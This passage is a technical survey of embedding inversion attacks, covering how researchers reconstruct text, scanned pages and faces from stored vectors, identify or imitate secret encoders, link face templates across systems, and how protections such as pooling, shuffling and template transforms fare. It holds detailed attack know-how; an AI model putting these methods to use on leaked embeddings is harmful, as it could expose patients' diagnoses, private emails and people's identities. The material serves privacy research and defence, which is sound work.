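They also mention as a limitation that they did not compare their results with guesses made without the embedding. A fluent guess on a common subject can score well on similarity in meaning by luck, so the comparison matters for those scores. It matters less for exact matches, because a guesser would seldom get all 60 to 80 characters right, even with repetitive prompts.

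The rates are far below the 92% reported in 2023, but this does not show that newer encoders are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and used no beam search. With 50 rounds and beam search, Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of Quora questions. Those questions average 16 tokens, which is probably about the length of the 2026 texts. An attacker who used more computing time would probably get higher rates than those in the table.

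### Filling in every position at once

Vec2text has to run the encoder in every round, which takes time and, with a commercial service, costs money. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) proposes an attack that needs the encoder only to prepare training data. The attack starts with 32 blanks. A network predicts the tokens for all the blanks together and fills them in over eight passes, during which it may blank out its least confident choices and try them again. Every layer of the network rescales and shifts the numbers passing through it according to the target embedding. Because the network sees all positions at once, a later word can affect an earlier one.

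Xiao reports that the network predicted 81.3% of tokens correctly for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 78.8% for EmbeddingGemma-300m and 76.0% for jina-embeddings-v3. These accuracies are for the training data, and Xiao cautions that they do not show how well the attack would work on new texts. They are also hard to compare with vec2text's results, because high token accuracy can still leave few texts entirely correct. At 81.3% accuracy, with errors spread at random, only about one 32-token text in 750 would have no errors (0.813³² ≈ 0.0013). In practice errors cluster in the harder texts, which leaves more of the others entirely correct, and the best exact-match rate Xiao found was 13.1%.

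Xiao attributes the gap to a lack of feedback, since nothing in the process checks whether the finished text has the right embedding. This fits the 4.2% that Morris and colleagues got when they removed the feedback. The two methods could be combined, with a fast first draft followed by a few rounds of correction. The corrector may not need to be specific to the encoder, since *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that a corrector trained on one encoder's failed inversions also improved guesses for three others.

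### Longer and less familiar texts

Attacks recover longer texts less accurately. The table shows token F1 scores, out of 100, for attacks on text-embedding-ada-002 by Morris and colleagues and in the reproduction by Seputis and colleagues, who tested 200 texts from each collection.

| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
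| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions passages | 95 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| TREC news articles | 128 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

Seputis and colleagues suspect that the reproduction's scores were lower because the network versions differed and the original tests used small samples.

The decline probably occurs because changing a word in a long text moves the embedding so little that the attacker's networks cannot work out which word it was. The vector itself has enough space, since 768 entries at 32 bits each take up 24,576 bits, while specifying 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes at most about 1,900 bits. Better networks or a longer search might therefore recover more, and Morris and colleagues found that results kept improving with more search. They tested nothing beyond 128 tokens, though people often embed documents of thousands of tokens as one vector.

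The attacker's training texts also need to be similar in length to the target text. In the reproduction, the network trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of web passages cut to 32 tokens. An attacker can't tell a text's length from its embedding, but could train networks for several lengths and keep the guess whose embedding is closest to the target embedding.

The subject of the text also affects reconstruction. Elaasar and Lopes kept all their texts within the same range of lengths, but their results on one encoder still varied from 9.8% to 47.4%. Zhu and colleagues trained an inverter similar to GEIA on Wikipedia and tested it on other collections. They scored it with BLEU-1, roughly the share of the reconstructed words that appear in the original. For one encoder, the score was 0.59 on Wikipedia biographies, 0.44 on news and 0.41 on medical research texts from PubMed.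 The lowest score was 0.13, on a collection called triage. Reconstruction was generally better on collections more similar to the training data.

An attacker can make up for some of this with more training data and a larger model, but needs both. When Zhu and colleagues trained on a small set of Wikipedia texts, the largest of their three attack models did no better than the smallest on most encoders, but when they trained on their largest set, it did clearly better on all of them. Publishers of an embedding dataset can withhold the source texts so that attackers have no closely matched text to train on, but the news and PubMed results show that attackers can still partly reconstruct the originals after training on text from elsewhere.

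### A thousand vectors for one page

Some search systems store many vectors for each item. For text, some applications need one vector per token because averaging the vectors loses too much detail. Gu, Kabir and colleagues (2023) attacked embeddings of this kind in *Towards Sentence Level Inference Attack Against Pre-trained Language Models*. They recovered up to 3.5 times as many sensitive keywords as earlier attacks, though many of their reconstructed sentences were poor.

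Search engines for scanned documents store even more. They treat each page as a picture, divide it into a grid of small squares and compute one vector per square. To score a page against a query, the system takes each query vector qᵢ, finds the page vector dⱼ that matches it best, and adds up the matches:

S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

In October 2026, Liu, Zhang and Xiao attacked these stored vectors in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*. Their main target was the encoder Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which computes a vector of 320 numbers for each 32-by-32-pixel square. Pages in their test averaged 1,241 vectors, or nearly 400,000 numbers. Each vector represented only the few characters in its square and some of their context.

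The attacker in this study has only the vectors and a set of public encoders and documents. The attacker first identifies which encoder produced the vectors, and the method picked the right one of 13 every time. The attacker then works out the shape of the page. The system stores the vectors row by row, and each square of the page usually resembles the one directly below it, so the attacker takes the spacing at which vectors in the list are most alike as the width of a row. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.

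The last step is to draw the page. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors. It starts from random noise and turns it into a page in 50 steps, each guided by the vectors. When a letter is uncertain, the generator draws one of the possibilities, whereas a network that predicted the page directly would average them into a blur.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 pages from eight professional fields and used text-recognition software to read the redrawn pages, which contained 47% of the original words. For comparison, the training page whose vectors were most similar to the target's contained 23%, because pages of the same kind share vocabulary. The difference was larger for numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which they call sensitive tokens. The redrawn pages contained 45% of these, and the most similar training pages contained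 15%. In one statistical table, which they chose as an example, 59 of 60 numbers were correct.

When they used a redrawn page as a search query, the system ranked the true source first among 19,252 pages in 98.4% of cases. With a different encoder doing the ranking, the figure was 97.7%. These results show how faithful the redrawn pages were, including many on which the software could read few words. The test does not identify anyone, and an attacker who already had the document could embed it and look for a match without redrawing the page.

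Liu and colleagues then tried two cheap protections, with these results:

| Stored vectors | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Pooled, a third as many | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled, a ninth as many | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |

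Pooling merges groups of vectors into one. Reducing the vectors to a ninth of their original number preserved 97.8% of the search quality. Shuffling the page vectors does not reduce search quality, because their order does not affect the score S. But the encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, so the vector still contains traces of its position. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict each vector's row and column, and after using it to restore the order, they could again match almost every page. Recovering the wording requires more precise positions, and at that task the attack did no better than returning the most similar training page.

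Pooling looks much stronger, but the researchers did not try to work out where the merged vectors belonged, so nobody yet knows whether it would withstand an attack designed for it.

An attacker cannot always read a page that is stored as many vectors. On a second encoder, ColQwen3.5-4.5B, the same attack ranked the source first for 70.2% of pages but recovered only 7.9% of the words, less than the 22.3% from the most similar training page. An inverter for the first encoder recovered 55.5% of words after training on the same public collections, so having less training data does not explain the poor recovery. Liu and colleagues could not determine which property of the second encoder protected the text.

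### What an inexact reconstruction gives away

Exact-match rates understate the harm, because an attacker seldom needs every word. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a clinical note read "abdominal ultrasound of a single pregnant uterus or first fetus". Their attack returned "abdominal ultrasound of pregnant pregnancy first", which is ungrammatical but reveals the pregnancy. In one note that Morris and colleagues reconstructed, the invented surname Arntson became Arpson, but the first name and the fact that an infant was on a breathing tube were recovered correctly. Anyone with a list of the hospital's patients could probably correct the surname.

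An attacker can sometimes recover the subject of a text but not the names in it. Li and colleagues generated ten reconstructions of a question about the population of Fresno in 2010. Seven did not name Fresno, although most were questions about a city's population in that year. In a chat message, the subject alone may reveal something personal. Li and colleagues also reconstructed a line about plants, hiking and environmental activism using five different encoders, and all five reconstructions mentioned a love of plants.

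Zhu and colleagues predicted attributes such as nationality, birthday or criminal charge directly from a text's embedding. They embedded each possible value and chose the one closest to the target vector, which requires no labelled examples. Because some services might refuse to embed texts of one or two words, the researchers also tried reconstructing the text first and comparing the possible values with the reconstruction. When they used the same encoder for both steps, this worked about as well as having the original text.

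False details in a reconstruction look just like true ones, which is a danger for the attacker and for anyone the attacker might wrongly accuse or expose. In the statistical table that Liu, Zhang and Xiao redrew, the one wrong number turned a rise of 58 into a fall of 53. They suggest drawing the page several times and trusting only what stays the same, but have not tested this. An attacker with the encoder can at least compare the embedding of a guess with the target, but a high similarity does not mean every word is right. The second guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 with the wrong birthday and town.

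## Does the attacker need access to the encoder?

To rebuild a text with vec2text, an attacker has to run the encoder that produced the target vector. The owner of a private database can make an attack harder and usually less accurate by keeping the encoder secret, but researchers have found several attacks that still work.

Some attackers could use leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs to train an imitation of the encoder, while *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) uses them to fit a linear map into the space of an encoder the attacker can run. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no leaked pairs, but the attacker must be able to query the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, for which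 the attacker needs only a large number of vectors.

| Attack | Leaked text–vector pairs | Queries to the encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation encoder | 8,000 | None | ROUGE-L of 22 on Wikipedia sentences |
| ALGEN | 1,000 | None | ROUGE-L of 41 on web text |
| Zero2Text | None | About 2,180 per text | ROUGE-L of 26 on web passages |
| vec2vec | None, but tens of thousands of vectors | None | Some information from up to 80% of 50 emails |

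ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the original and the reconstruction. The first three results are for OpenAI encoders, but the encoders and texts differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

### Working out which encoder it was

An attacker may be able to identify the encoder even if the owner does not name it. The length of the vectors rules out many candidates but seldom leaves only one. Of the 13 public encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, six return vectors with 768 entries. If even one leaked vector comes with its text, the attacker can run the text through each remaining candidate and see which one returns that vector.

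Raelijohn and colleagues identified encoders from the documents that a search system returned. Of the 7,433 questions they generated, 1,249 distinguished all the encoders when the system returned three documents, and 4,547 did when it returned five. Strings of random letters also worked. A chatbot built on the search system usually refused to answer them, but the system still retrieved documents. An operator can make identification harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the query. A cut-off of 0.6 reduced the 1,249 useful questions to 194, but with some encoders it also removed many relevant documents.

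Liu, Zhang and Xiao identified the encoder used on scanned pages from the stored vectors, without needing a working search system. All these methods require the attacker's list of candidate encoders to include the right one, so they fail if a company trained its own.

### Imitating the encoder

Huang and colleagues imagine a breach that exposes a few thousand documents with their vectors. The attacker builds an imitation encoder by adding a layer of weights to a public encoder and adjusting that layer until the output resembles the leaked vectors. Training penalises the distance between the imitation's vector for a text and the leaked one, and also any mismatch between the two sets of vectors in how similar the texts are to one another. The attacker can then embed any amount of public text with the imitation and train an inverter like GEIA on the resulting pairs of text and vectors.

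With 8,000 leaked pairs, Huang and colleagues' attack scored 22 on vectors from text-embedding-ada-002, while GEIA trained on the leaked pairs alone scored 14. The choice of public encoder made little difference. The attack did about half as well with 2,000 pairs as it did with the real encoder, and more than 70% as well with 8,000. It did worse on longer sentences.

Their figures for medical notes are much higher. Using 4,000 leaked pairs, they recovered 99% of ages and 79% of diseases from the first sentences of notes in MIMIC-III. These results may be inflated, because if the test notes or close copies of them were in the leaked set, the inverter could have reproduced memorized text. In all three examples they print, the reconstruction matches the original except for one or two synonyms, such as "woman" for "female". The reconstructions look just like the variants their method adds to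 the leaked set, which a language model writes under a two-word limit.

### Fitting a linear map

Chen and colleagues trained an inverter once, using 150,000 public sentences and a public encoder. They then looked for a matrix W that would convert the secret encoder's vectors into ones this inverter could invert.

Let the rows of a matrix X be the leaked vectors, and let the rows of Y be the public encoder's vectors for the same texts. The attacker wants XW to be close to Y, and so minimises

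‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error over the leaked pairs. The second penalises large weights, and the attacker sets its strength by choosing λ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

2Xᵀ(XW − Y) + 2λW = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This is called ridge regression. Each entry of a translated vector is a weighted sum of all the entries of the original, and the formula gives the weights that best fit the leaked pairs without becoming too large.

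Suppose two encoders each output two numbers and differ only by a quarter turn. The leaked vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then correspond to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are the rows of W when λ = 0. The attacker can use W to translate (0.6, 0.8), a vector whose text never leaked, into (−0.8, 0.6), which is the same quarter turn. With λ = 0.1, the result is (−0.73, 0.55), which is shorter but points in the same direction.

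Chen and colleagues used no penalty (λ = 0). A positive λ helps when there are fewer pairs than entries in a vector, because XᵀX then has no inverse and many different matrices fit the pairs perfectly.

With 1,000 pairs, the translated vectors from OpenAI's encoders had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the correct ones. The inverter was the weaker part of the attack, since it scored only 54 on vectors from its own encoder. With a single pair, the attack scored about 10, hardly better than the 7 from random vectors, though Chen and colleagues describe it as partly successful. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

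A map fitted to texts on one subject may not work on another. Kim and colleagues fitted ALGEN's map on 1,000 pairs from general web text and tested it on medical research papers. The average similarity between translated and true vectors was only about 0.3.

### Queries without leaked pairs

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a new map for every target vector. The attacker must be able to query the encoder, as any customer of a commercial encoder can, but does not need its weights.

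The attack builds the text one token at a time. At each step, a small language model proposes 1,000 possible next tokens. The attacker embeds each resulting text with a public encoder and uses W to estimate what the target's encoder would return. Here W maps the public encoder's space to the target's, the reverse of its direction in ALGEN. The attacker sends only the most promising texts to the target's encoder and uses the returned embeddings as new pairs to recalculate W. Each candidate's score combines its probability under the language model with the similarity between its embedding and the one being inverted. Similarity counts for more as the estimates from W become more accurate. The attacker keeps the ten best candidates for the next step.

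Kim and colleagues limited the reconstructions to 32 tokens. Each took about 2,180 queries totaling 13,880 tokens, which would cost about a seventh of a cent at the price Morris and colleagues paid in 2023. For text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored about 26 on both web passages and medical papers. ALGEN, using 1,000 pairs from other text, scored about 14 on each. Vec2text scored only 8, but Kim and colleagues had trained it on the same 1,000 pairs instead of its usual millions, so we can't conclude much from this about how well it performs with its usual training data.

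Zero2Text recovers a passage's topic and some names more often than its exact wording. One passage began by describing BACnet, a protocol for building automation, and the reconstruction began "This is a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems".

### Translating vectors with nothing else to go on

Vec2vec is meant for an attacker who has a file of vectors from an unknown encoder but doesn't have the original texts and can't query the encoder. The attacker embeds other texts with a public encoder and trains a translator between the two sets of vectors, even though no text was embedded by both encoders.

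The translator consists of several small networks. An adapter A₁ takes vectors from the unknown encoder into a shared space, and a second adapter, A₂, does the same for the public encoder. A common network T processes the vectors from both. Two output adapters lead back out, B₁ to the unknown encoder's space and B₂ to the public one's. To translate an unknown vector u, the attacker computes

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

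and F₂ translates in the other direction. The attacker has no correct translations to train on, so training relies on four indirect penalties, or losses:

- The adversarial loss comes from additional networks that learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. Others try to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from. Training penalises the translator when these networks succeed.
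- The reconstruction loss, ‖B₁(T(A₁(u))) − u‖², penalises any change to a vector that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own encoder's space.
- The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖², does the same for a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- The last loss keeps the pairwise similarities among translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

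A translator trained with only the adversarial loss could turn every vector into a realistic vector for the wrong text. When Jha and colleagues removed the cycle-consistency loss, the pairwise loss or the adversarial networks in the shared space, the share of passages matched correctly fell from 91% to zero.

They trained each translator on 1 million 64-token passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the vectors of new passages. For 82–100% of these passages, depending on the encoders, the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. The average cosine similarity between the translated vector and the right one was between 0.74 and 0.92.

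The similarities are a poor measure of success. For one pair of encoders, an older matching method reached an average similarity of 0.85 but almost never found the right passage, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found it 93% of the time. Some of the high accuracies are also weak evidence that the translation works, because three of the five main encoders are built on the same language model, BERT. Their vectors are so alike that the right passage was nearly always closest without any translation. Results between unrelated encoders are stronger evidence, because untranslated vectors did no better than chance there.

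### What vec2vec recovered from medical records and emails

Jha and colleagues applied these translators to 8,192 patient records from MIMIC-III, labelled from a set of 2,673 disease descriptions. They embedded each description with the public encoder and picked the ten closest to each translated vector. With unrelated encoders, at least one of the ten was right for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% when the same encoder embedded both records and descriptions. Translation therefore exposed some diagnoses, but far fewer than access to the encoder would have. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24–38% of the time, about as often as with the true vectors.

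They also ran ZSInvert, the inverter that needs no training, on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. The language model GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions leaked some information about up to 80% of the emails, depending on the encoders. This test is easy to pass because a reconstruction only has to get part of the subject right. One email about an expense report ready for approval came out as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". Other reconstructions revealed names of people and companies, financial information and lunch orders.

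A real attacker might get worse results than Jha and colleagues, who trained their translators on both encoders' embeddings of Natural Questions passages before applying them to emails and medical records. Someone who stole a hospital's vectors would have no such embeddings from the hospital's encoder and would have to train on the stolen vectors.

### Do encoders share one geometry?

Jha and colleagues explain their success with a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the original in 2024, suggesting that large neural networks come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, converge on one geometry even if their designs and training examples differ. "Geometry" here means the pattern of similarities between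 texts. Two maps of a city can similarly have north in different directions and still agree on which places are close together. They also conjecture that someone can use this shared geometry to learn to translate between the networks without any pairs.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for this. It replaces vec2vec's networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another, and pairs clusters across the two encoders so that these similarities match as closely as possible. It repeats this 30 times, uses the paired clusters as landmarks to match individual vectors roughly, then fits a rotation to the matches and refines it. The resulting map found the right passage 96–100% of the time for all 20 combinations of encoders. A rotation preserves angles,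 so this could hardly work unless the encoders arranged the passages in much the same way.

Different encoders don't arrange texts identically, though. Dar's translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49–0.71 with the true ones, although the method lowers these figures by first subtracting each set's average vector. Encoders also differ in which texts they place closest to a query. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which encoders with similar overall representations often retrieved largely different documents when each returned ten. Their own method for identifying encoders relies on such differences.

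Translation also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material. Between unrelated encoders, vec2vec found the right tweet among 800 in 53–100% of cases, but the right medical record among 8,192 in only 1–60%. The medical result is ambiguous because patient records resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to pick out, and the average cosine similarities were only slightly lower than for Wikipedia passages. When one encoder was CLIP, which handles images as well as text, vec2vec found the right passage in 0–72% of cases.

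The results fit a weaker claim, that text encoders arrange subjects in broadly similar ways but differ in the details. That would explain why an attacker who has only the vectors can often recover what an email was about but not its wording.

### How many vectors, and how many attempts?

Vec2vec requires many leaked vectors. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues reduced the number of vectors from the source encoder while keeping 1 million from the other. The translator found the right passage 92% of the time with 1 million source vectors and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000.

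Training usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor and often failed. For unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, versus 14 of 15 for related ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An attacker without pairs cannot measure accuracy and would have to judge each run by other signs, such as whether the reconstructed texts made sense.

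Dar removed much of this difficulty. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used about 26,000 vectors from each encoder. Repeated runs gave almost the same result. But both sets of vectors came from Natural Questions, so the clusters covered the same subjects. Nobody has shown that the method would work if the stolen vectors came from medical notes and the attacker had only Wikipedia to compare them with.

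A public release normally names its encoder, so an attacker has no reason to imitate the encoder or translate its vectors. These methods matter most for stolen databases and for files that circulate without documentation. Even then, an attacker would probably try the best-known encoders first.

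## What do image embeddings reveal about the people in a picture?

An attacker who has the embedding of a photograph may learn who is in it, what they look like or what kind of room they were in. How much the attacker can learn depends mostly on the encoder. Face-recognition systems compute embeddings, called face templates, to identify people. General-purpose encoders such as CLIP compute embeddings for searching and sorting pictures of anything, and many of those pictures include people.

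### What each kind of encoder learns

Developers train a face-recognition encoder on photographs labelled by person. In a common scheme, each person in the training set gets a direction of their own in the embedding space. Let θⱼ be the angle between a photograph's embedding and person j's direction, and let y be the person who is really in the photograph. The penalty for that photograph is

L = −log( exp(s cos θ_y) / Σⱼ exp(s cos θⱼ) )

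where s is a scaling factor. The penalty is small only if the embedding points much more closely towards the right person's direction than towards anyone else's. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, surveyed face encoders published since 2015 and found that most use this formula or a relative of it. ArcFace, one of the best known, adds a margin to θ_y, so training has to bring each photograph closer still to the right direction. Afterwards the developers discard the directions and keep the encoder, which places photographs of one person close together even if that person was not in the training set.

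General encoders learn without identity labels, so any information about identity in their embeddings is a by-product of their training. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, some of which name famous people. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, and SSCD learns to recognise edited copies of a picture.

### Right matches and wrong ones

To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings and accepts the pair if the similarity reaches a threshold. The true-accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-accept rate means little without the false-accept rate at the same threshold.

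An attacker who compares one released vector with a gallery of a million named photographs, at a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, will match about 100 strangers. If the true-accept rate is 20% and the gallery has one photograph of the right person, that person will be among the matches one time in five. According to *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST reports face-recognition results at a false-accept rate of 1 in a million. At that rate, the same search would match about one stranger.

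### Rebuilding a face from its template

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, reconstruct faces from templates with IPA-FaceID, an image generator that anyone can download. IPA-FaceID takes a face template and a text prompt and produces a new picture of that face, but it works only with templates from one encoder. Their attack, FEM (face embedding mapping), adds a small network that converts templates from other systems into a form IPA-FaceID can use.

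The attacker runs public photographs of faces through the target system's encoder and the generator's encoder, which gives a pair of templates, e′ and e, for each photograph. The attacker then trains a three-layer network M to minimise the average squared difference between M(e′) and e. To attack a leaked template, the attacker converts it with M and gives the result to the generator with the prompt "front portrait of a person". The attacker must be able to query the target system but doesn't need its weights. Each picture takes about 2.6 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for MAP2V, an earlier attack that needs no training.

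Han and colleagues tested FEM on 1,000 people whose photographs they had not used in training. They generated five pictures from each template and measured how often four other face-recognition systems accepted the pictures as the right person. With the better version of the network, the average acceptance rate was 84% for one of the two ordinary face encoders they attacked and 77% for the other. Without the conversion step, the rate was 6–8%.

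They also attacked four privacy-preserving systems, including one of their own. These systems mostly disguise the photograph before the encoder processes it, for example by transforming it into frequencies, and leave the template unchanged. FEM scored 83–84% on three of them and 68% on the fourth, so hiding the photograph from an observer does little to protect someone whose template leaks.

An operator might store parts of each template on different servers. Han and colleagues simulated a partial leak by replacing the missing entries with zeros. When less than 30% of a template leaked, ArcFace still accepted 32.5% of the pictures, compared with 76% for complete templates. Fawkes, a tool that makes faint changes to photographs to mislead face recognition, reduced the average acceptance rate across the four systems from 84% to 48% when applied beforehand.

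Other methods alter the template itself. PolyProtect passes the template's entries through polynomials that differ for each user, SlerpFace rotates the template towards random noise, and MLP-Hash passes it through a random network and keeps only binary outputs. The table shows the share of pictures that each checking system accepted after Han and colleagues retrained FEM on the altered templates.

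| Template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

MLP-Hash looks weak here partly because Han and colleagues used the same random network for every user, although the method is meant to use a different one for each. The result shows what could happen to an operator who did the same. The MobileFace column reflects the behavior of MobileFace more than the pictures themselves, since the other three systems rejected most of the faces generated from SlerpFace and PolyProtect templates.

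All these figures use a lenient false-accept rate of 1 in 100. Results for most of the earlier inversion attacks that Kim, Paik and colleagues list are reported at 1 in 1,000 or stricter. A rate of 84% is so far above 1% that the pictures must carry a good deal of the person's identity, but fewer would pass the stricter checks of a bank or an airport.

FEM needs a new network for every target encoder. Shen and colleagues built an attack for templates from unknown encoders. They trained five networks, one for each broad family of face encoders, and a classifier that estimates which family a template came from. The attack blends the five outputs according to that estimate and passes the result to a face generator. On seven encoders left out of training, they report an average 40% improvement in the true-accept rate over earlier attacks.

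### Searching, drawing and naming

An attacker can learn a lot from a face template without a dedicated inverter. Rubab, Tong and Ross (*Unmasking Face Embeddings*, 2026) used least squares to fit a linear map from face templates to CLIP's space, much as ALGEN does for text. Fitting the map takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. It requires pictures run through both encoders, but no labels. The attacker can then use a converted template with software made for CLIP embeddings.

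Converted face templates can be searched with text. Rubab and colleagues tried nine queries about age, gender and ethnicity, such as "an old person", and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means every matching face ranked above all the others. The best converted templates scored 0.77, the same as CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs, while templates converted with a random map scored 0.29. The face encoders were trained only to tell people apart, but an attacker could still sort their templates by demographic group without training a probe.

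A general image generator can also draw a likeness of a person from an image embedding. The generated pictures matched the originals on 76–83% of seven features such as glasses, beard and baldness, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces. They were not close enough for face recognition, as their ArcFace similarity to the original averaged less than 0.1, compared with 0.49 for two real photographs of one person.

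The third use is to identify the person behind a template by name, without a gallery of faces. Rubab and colleagues embedded the names of 500 celebrities with CLIP's text encoder and picked the name closest to each converted template. That name was correct for 63% of templates from the best face encoder and 17% of those from ArcFace. Random guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time. With CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs, the closest name was correct 89% of the time.

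This works because CLIP's training data included captioned photographs of the celebrities. In another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the attack correctly named 95% of templates for people with more than 50 photographs, but only 12% for people with one. It is also poor at detecting when a person is not on the list. When Rubab and colleagues put only half the people on the list and allowed 1% of the templates of everyone else to be wrongly named, they correctly named 26% of the templates of people on the list. Most private individuals are therefore fairly safe from this attack, but not from an attacker who has a named photograph of them and can run the face encoder.

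Using different encoders doesn't reliably prevent linkage either. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by the same three researchers, compared templates from pairs of face-recognition models. For one pair, the closest match in LFW was the right person 0.2% of the time before alignment and 99.6% of the time after a simple rotation aligned the templates. If two companies hold templates of the same customers, those templates could be matched this way by someone who can run both encoders on the same photographs to find the rotation.

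### How much identity do general encoders keep?

In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) audited four general encoders, then proposed a projection to remove identity from their embeddings. They used cropped photographs of celebrities from CelebA and VGGFace2, with 20 photographs per person. They trained a linear probe on 320 people. The probe is a matrix W that re-weights embeddings so that photographs of the same person become more similar, and it scores a pair of embeddings u and v by cos(uW, vW). They chose the score threshold on 80 other people and tested it on a further 80.

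The table shows true-accept rates at a target false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. The ranges cover results for attackers with 1, 4 or 16 training photographs of each person.

| Encoder | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16–20% | 4–14% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–6% | 1.5–5% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–7% | 3–10% |
| SSCD | 7–10% | 1–4.5% |
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 94% | 71–80% |
| AdaFace (face recognition) | 94% | 32–66% |

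George and colleagues conclude that CLIP and DINOv2 make very little information about identity accessible. The gap between general and face-recognition encoders is too wide to be due to chance, but the individual percentages are unreliable because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people. That is too few to measure a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, since a single false match would already be a rate of about 1.6 in 10,000. Even a threshold that produced no false matches could have a true false-accept rate of about 1 in 2,100.

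The results also vary considerably between runs. George and colleagues report 7.3% for CLIP on CelebA in a separate analysis with 16 photographs per person, compared with 19.8% in their main table. A non-linear probe reached 18–27% for CLIP on CelebA but only 1–2% on VGGFace2.

All four authors work for Persona, an identity-verification company. They write that businesses fighting fraud want to spot forged documents and reused backgrounds, but that privacy law and company policy prevent many of them from using biometrics. A finding that general encoders reveal little about identity suits a company in that market. That doesn't justify dismissing the audit, which includes the figures that weaken its finding, but an independent test would carry more weight.

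Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, found substantial identity information in the embeddings of larger versions of CLIP. They compared the embeddings directly, without training a probe. Their test included 87 million pairs of different people from LFW, a dataset of face photos, which was enough to measure a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 accurately. At that rate, OpenAI's version correctly matched 63% of same-person pairs, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, matched 65%. On a larger and harder collection of 50,000 people, the rates were 31% and 33%. ArcFace, a model built for face recognition, reached about 99% on both datasets.

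The encoder's size probably explains part of the difference, because George and colleagues used a small CLIP that produces 512 numbers per picture. The studies also used different photographs. LFW consists largely of public figures, whose pictures may have been in CLIP's training data, so neither study shows how well CLIP would match photographs of someone who rarely appears online.

The false-accept rate chosen for a test can make these encoders look much better or worse. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports a true-accept rate of 96.8% on LFW at a false-accept rate of 1 in 100. At that false-accept rate, searching a gallery of a million people would return about 10,000 false matches.

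### A failed reconstruction can still hide an identity

George and colleagues also tried to rebuild faces from the embeddings with four published inversion methods. Faces rebuilt from face-recognition embeddings passed as the right person 67–100% of the time. For the general encoders, three of the methods succeeded 1–9% of the time and the fourth hardly ever did.

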